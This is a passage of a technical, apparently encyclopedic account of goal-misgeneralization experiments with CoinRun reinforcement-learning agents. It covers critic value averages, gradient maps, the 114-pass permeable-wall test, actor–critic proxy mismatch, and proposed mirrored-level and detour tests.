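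An average can also dilute a strong response that occurs only in certain frames. The critic's value estimate might change in response to a coin only when the coin is right beside the character, as it always was just before a reward in training. If one in ten of the frames with a coin were like this, and the value rose by one standard deviation in those, the average would rise by only 0.1 standard deviations, which the comparison could miss.

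Opposite effects could also cancel out. A coin ahead of the agent could raise the value estimate because the agent may run into it, while a coin behind could lower the estimate because an agent that never turns back has missed its reward. If each effect were 0.5 standard deviations, an even mix of the two positions would show no average effect. Separate results for coins on the left and on the right would have been a simple check, but the 2022 paper doesn't report them.

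The two groups of images may also have differed in other ways. If the images came from levels with random coin positions, chance would have balanced the terrain between the groups fairly well. But an episode ends when the agent touches the coin, so frames from past the coin come only from rollouts in which the agent missed it. Those levels may have more coins on high ledges, and their terrain may affect the value estimate.

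None of these possibilities would explain why the value was so much higher at the end of the level. They only allow for a small, local or mixed response to coins, which would fit the 2021 impression that the critic may have reacted slightly to the coin. The data still make it unlikely that the critic generally assigns much higher values to frames with coins in them.

### Gradient maps of the wall and the coin

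To find out which features at the end of the level raised the value, Koch and colleagues made gradient maps. For each pixel, they calculated how fast the value estimate changes as the pixel's colour changes, and averaged the result over the three colour channels:

G = (∂V/∂red + ∂V/∂green + ∂V/∂blue) / 3.

Each map was divided by its largest absolute value and blurred slightly. In the published maps, blue marks a positive influence on the value estimate and red a negative one.

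The attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. On both ordinary and altered levels, the wall had large attribution, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws did only occasionally. This suggests that the wall is an important part of what the critic responds to at the end of a level.

The researchers warn that the attribution signs are hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to have positive attribution, although they can only kill the agent. The OpenAI team had seen similar oddities. Koch and colleagues therefore used only the size of the attribution, so the maps indicate that the value estimate is sensitive to the wall, but not that the wall raises it. The evidence for a rise comes from the averages over the 950 images and from the 2021 rollout.

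They say one can conclude from the maps alone only that the wall appears more important than the coin, and that the coin "might nevertheless also be somewhat important".

There is also a technical reason for the same caution. Where the value estimate has levelled off, making a coin slightly brighter may not change it, even though deleting the coin would lower it.

Averaging over colour channels can also hide a response. A yellow coin has a lot of red and green but little blue, so a network that detects yellow may respond positively to red and green and negatively to blue. If the slopes were, say, +1, +1 and −2, their average would be zero, and the map would show no response at the coin even if the absolute value were taken after averaging. The same could happen to a coloured wall, but the artwork for walls varies between levels while the coin is always yellow, so averaging may hide responses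 to the coin more than responses to walls.

Because the researchers divided each map by its own maximum, equally bright spots in different maps can represent very different effects. The wall and the coin can be compared reliably only within one frame. Even there, brightness shows the influence of single pixels rather than whole objects, and a tall wall covers many more pixels than a coin.

### What an accurate critic would predict

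A critic learns to predict how much reward the current actor will get, not how much a better player could get. If a relocated coin lies on a high ledge and the agent is going to run underneath it, an accurate critic would give the coin little weight, because this agent won't collect it. A weak response to coins in the middle of a level is therefore not enough to show that the critic is inaccurate.

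The end of the level is a better test. An agent that stands at the wall with no coin in reach and never turns back will get no more reward, so the accurate value is zero or close to it. On an ordinary level, the agent at the same spot is about to touch the coin, so the accurate value is close to the maximum. The 2022 averages indicate that this critic's values stay high at the end of the level even when no coin is visible.

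This error is understandable, since the value that the critic assigns there is accurate for every level it trained on.

The result concerns only the critic, because the published analyses applied the interpretability tools to the value function alone. Rohin Shah, in a draft newsletter summary he posted as a comment on the 2021 post, wrote that the tools had shown that both the policy and the value function focused much more on the wall than on the coin. The post's claims about the policy rest on how the agents behaved, and the 2022 comparison and gradient maps also used only the critic's output. These analyses can't establish that the actor heads for the wall, and a later test with an altered wall found that the actor's and critic's outputs disagree.

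The critic's preference could still influence the actor if training continued. PPO judges each step partly by its prediction error,

δ = reward + 0.999 × V(next frame) − V(current frame).

If an agent misses a relocated coin and its value estimate rises from 0.85 to 0.90 as it approaches the wall, the temporal-difference error δ is about +0.05 even though the reward is zero. On this step, PPO would therefore reinforce the move towards the wall. This effect would last until the critic learned that no reward follows at the wall. Training on relocated coins after long ordinary training may therefore still reinforce running to the end to some extent, although no one has measured how long this lasts in CoinRun.

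## The end wall that agents could pass through

The critic's values are highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin is visible there. This doesn't show what the actor is heading for, and relocating the coin can't show it either, because the agent would finish at the solid wall whether it was heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall, or just moving right.

Langosco and colleagues name "navigating towards a tall, left-facing wall" as another objective that would explain what their agent did. To distinguish this objective from moving right, they changed the wall so that the character could pass through it. Lee Sharkey, who had also thought of the relocation test, designed and ran the experiment with Langosco's help.

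Touching a coin ends the episode, so in the runs that counted the coin was either somewhere else in the level or missing.

### What each reading predicts

With a permeable wall, the readings no longer predict the same behaviour once the character touches it.

| Reading | Prediction at a permeable wall |
|---|---|
| Wall | The agent stays at the wall, or turns back to it after passing through |
| Move-right | The agent passes through and keeps going right |
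| End of level, meaning the spot where the coin used to lie | The agent stays near that spot, or turns back to it |
| End of level, meaning the furthest point it can reach | The agent passes through and goes on until something stops it |

Langosco and colleagues discuss only the wall and move-right predictions. The end-of-level reading needs two rows because "the end" is ambiguous when the character can go past the wall.

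The two versions are also hard to distinguish from the other readings. The network has no memory, so it can't track how far it has come and can recognize the usual end of a level only by its appearance. The wall is the most obvious sign of the end, so an agent that heads for the end by sight behaves much like one that heads for the wall. An agent that heads for the furthest reachable point behaves much like one that moves right.

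### 114 passes out of 114

Whenever the agent reached the permeable wall, it went through and continued to the right. This happened in all 114 cases.

Even a perfect record leaves room for a small rate of stopping. Suppose the agent stops at the wall with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it never stops in 114 cases is

(1 − p)¹¹⁴.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.6%, so that is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate of stopping. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.2%. An agent that usually stopped at walls could not plausibly have produced this result.

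The bound applies only to the network or networks tested, not to every network the same training might produce. Langosco and colleagues write of "the agent" and don't say whether the 114 cases came from several training runs. If they came from ten networks, none of which stopped, the same calculation would still allow up to 26% of networks trained this way to stop. If they came from one network, they would be very weak evidence about the others. The agents in the relocation test behaved alike across training runs, which makes a large difference at the wall less likely, but the researchers would need to test several networks to rule it out.

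### A proxy of a proxy

Langosco and colleagues also plotted the critic's value estimate for one run, which they describe as typical. The estimate was highest around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The agent kept moving right, past the position with the highest estimate.

They conclude that the critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and that the actor learned to move right instead of going to the wall. They call the actor's rule a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because each substitution works in training but can fail elsewhere.

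The two halves of this conclusion are not equally well supported. The agent passed through the wall 114 times, but the researchers published the critic's curve for only one of those runs, so it is less clear that they checked the critic's peak in all of them.

The way PPO assigns credit gives the phrase some support. The actor learns partly from actual rewards and partly from the critic's estimates of rewards still to come. With Langosco and colleagues' settings, the coin's reward directly supplies 0.95ⁿ of the credit for an action n steps before the coin. At 20 steps, this is about 36%, and the critic's estimates supply the other 64%. Over most of a level, then, the actor learns mainly to do what raises the critic's estimate.

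The researchers attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and critic tend to learn different rules from the same experience. A simpler explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the two outputs have different tasks. The critic's output has to change as the character crosses the level, because a nearby coin with no hazards in front of it is worth more than a distant one. Predicting this value well requires signs of progress, such as the wall. The actor can press right in most frames without information about how near the end is. Both outputs could therefore be exactly right on ordinary levels and still disagree at a wall that the character can pass through.

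Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. In CoinRun, a critic that responded correctly to relocated coins would not by itself make a trained actor move towards them.

The critic would matter again if training continued with the permeable wall, just as it would with relocated coins. Suppose the value estimate fell from 0.90 to 0.60 as the character went through (both figures are invented). With no reward on that step, the prediction error would be

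0.999 × 0.60 − 0.90 ≈ −0.30,

so PPO would make the step through the wall less likely. An agent that passed through every time in the test might therefore learn to stay at the wall for a while.

### How the description of the goal changed

In 2021, before the group published the wall test, they usually described the agent's goal as reaching the far right end of the level. They also called it "move right", meaning a simple rule about actions rather than a goal the agent identifies by sight. They grouped the CoinRun agent with the maze agent that always went to the top right corner. They did not yet distinguish the actor's proxy from the critic's.

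The 2022 paper divides this category into a "directional proxy", which it attributes to the CoinRun actor, and a "location proxy", which it attributes to the maze agent and the CoinRun critic. The idea of a move-right rule was already present in 2021, so the new claim is that the actor and critic differ.

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues still use the older description, giving "navigating to the right-hand end of the level" as their hypothesis for CoinRun. A few sentences later, they say their experiments confirm the move-right hypothesis over the move-to-wall hypothesis. The two statements are consistent only if "the end" means the furthest point the agent can reach.

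Later researchers have not settled on one description either. Shah and colleagues write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their own agent's misgeneralized goal was to reach the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues treat the proxy as getting to the right. Neither group altered the wall, so their wording is not evidence for either description.

### Why an agent might pass a wall it was heading for

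"Confirm" overstates what the wall test can show. The fact that agents passed through the wall is good evidence that they had not learned to stop there, but they could still have learned to head for it. The paper does not raise this objection or the ones that follow, which come from the way the agents were trained.

As with the agent that kept jumping against the solid wall, the problem is that training episodes ended when the agent reached the end of the level. A network that steered by the wall would have had no practice at staying beside a wall or being inside one. Its most likely response might be to keep pressing the same button.

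This limits how much even a large number of passes can show. Let h be the probability that a wall-seeking network would stop or turn back despite never having practised it. If it would not, it passes through every time. The probability of 114 passes is then about 1 − h on the wall reading and close to 1 on the move-right reading, so the result favours the move-right reading by a factor of about

1 / (1 − h).

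The factor is 10 if h is 0.9, which is fairly strong evidence, but only 2 if h is 0.5. More passes by the same network would hardly change either figure, because the remaining doubt is about what a wall-seeking network would do.

The agent's failure to return to the wall is even weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues do not describe what lies on the far side, but no training episode took place there. The agent does not remember passing the wall, so it must choose its next move from an unfamiliar picture with the wall on the left or out of view. The most similar picture in training may be the start of a level, where the character stands near the left-hand edge and going right is correct. This resemblance alone could lead an agent to move away from the wall.

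The same problem affects the critic's curve. A fall in value beyond the wall could mean that the critic assigns a higher value to the wall than to what comes after it, or that its output drops in any scene it was never trained on. The peak just before the wall is more informative, since the frames there resemble ordinary training frames.

The agents' passes through the wall also give no reason to return to the simplest move-right rule, which is to press right whatever the picture shows. The retest with the scripted policy had already provided evidence against that rule. Going right whenever the way looks safe fits the evidence better.

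A goal of getting as far right as possible also fits the agents' behavior. Langosco and colleagues write that the actor "navigates as far right as possible", which could describe either that goal or a habit of moving right. A level could distinguish the two if the direct way right were a dead end and the only way on led back to the left for a few steps. An agent trying to get as far right as possible should turn back and go around, while an agent with a habit of moving right should stay in the dead end. A permeable wall can't test this because the way through it is straight ahead.

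### Mirrored levels

Mirroring the level is a direct way to distinguish an agent that learned to move right from one that learned to move toward an object. The character then starts at the far right, and the coin and end wall are at the far left, so an agent that follows a rule to move right moves away from the wall.

Mirroring the level would be a less informative test than it seems, because the wall is usually off screen at the start. Even an agent that was seeking the wall would probably go right, as it did in training until the wall came into view, and get stuck at the wrong end without a chance to show a preference.

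A better version would start the character a short distance from the end wall, with the wall visible on the left, open ground on the right and no coin on screen. Moving left would favour the wall reading. Moving right would favour the move-right reading, but less strongly, because the network's dense layers have hardly any training with an end wall on the left of the picture. A mirrored wall also faces the other way, and the network that OpenAI studied had a feature specifically for left-facing walls. Such a network might not detect a mirrored wall as the same object.

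Researchers could reduce both problems by using mirrored levels in training too. If half of the training levels ran from right to left, with the coin still beside the end wall, going right would no longer reliably earn the reward. Relocating the coin afterwards would show whether agents run to the wall when they can't rely on a simple directional rule.

This would change the task in another way. Halfway through a level, a network without memory may be unable to tell from a single frame which end the agent started from. The researchers would have to give the network a memory or add a visible sign of the correct direction. The agent might then learn to follow the sign, which would be a new proxy.

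### Rival targets and detours

Another test comes from discussions of shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many separate influences that rewards have built up during training. The experimenter places several things that went together with reward in training so that going for one means a detour from another, then varies the distances. If moving a target closer can draw the agent off its route to a different one, the agent probably responds to both. If the agent never takes even a short detour for a target, it probably does not value that target.

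A CoinRun level could fork into three routes, with one leading to a coin, another to a copy of the end wall, and a third continuing to the right. The routes would have to be one-way, for example with a drop too high to jump back up, because otherwise an agent could visit the wall and go back for the coin.

The training discount gives an idea of how large a detour to expect. If the agent values two targets at V₁ and V₂ and discounts each step by 0.1%, it should accept extra steps for the more valuable target up to about

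ln(V₁ / V₂) / 0.001.

A target worth 5% more would justify a detour of about 49 steps, and one worth twice as much would justify almost 700. An extra hazard that killed the agent 5% of the time would cancel out the 5% advantage. Safe detours of a few steps would therefore be a sensitive test. If an agent refused one for a clearly visible coin, and the route used moves it had practised, that would be evidence that it assigned hardly any extra value to the coin.

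Some experiments in other games come close to this design. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). They did not vary the distances to find out how far the agent would go for the object it preferred. They left out mazes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, because touching the line first would not have shown a preference. A CoinRun fork would need a similar rule for coins that lie directly on the way to the wall.

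In the keys-and-chests game, the top right corner of the screen displays the keys that the agent has collected. Their agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures, leaving chests unopened that would have earned it a reward. A habit of moving in one direction would not explain why it collected keys all over the maze, so its attraction to keys is better established than any attraction of the CoinRun agent to the wall.

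Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a scoring method that would suit such tests. They gave each of their maze agents a second score, using a reward for pursuing the proxy. They had never used this reward in training. They also checked how well the agents did on levels where the proxy and the intended objective coincide. They concluded from both measures that the agents that earned little true reward were still capable and were pursuing the proxy. For CoinRun, researchers could define one score for touching the wall and another for distance travelled to the right. An agent that finished an ordinary level would do well on both, so the scores would be useful only on levels where the two goals conflict.

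As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a mirrored-level or detour test of a CoinRun agent. The researchers who described the detour test had been planning similar experiments but switched to text adventures played by language models, which they expected to reveal more about how training shapes values.
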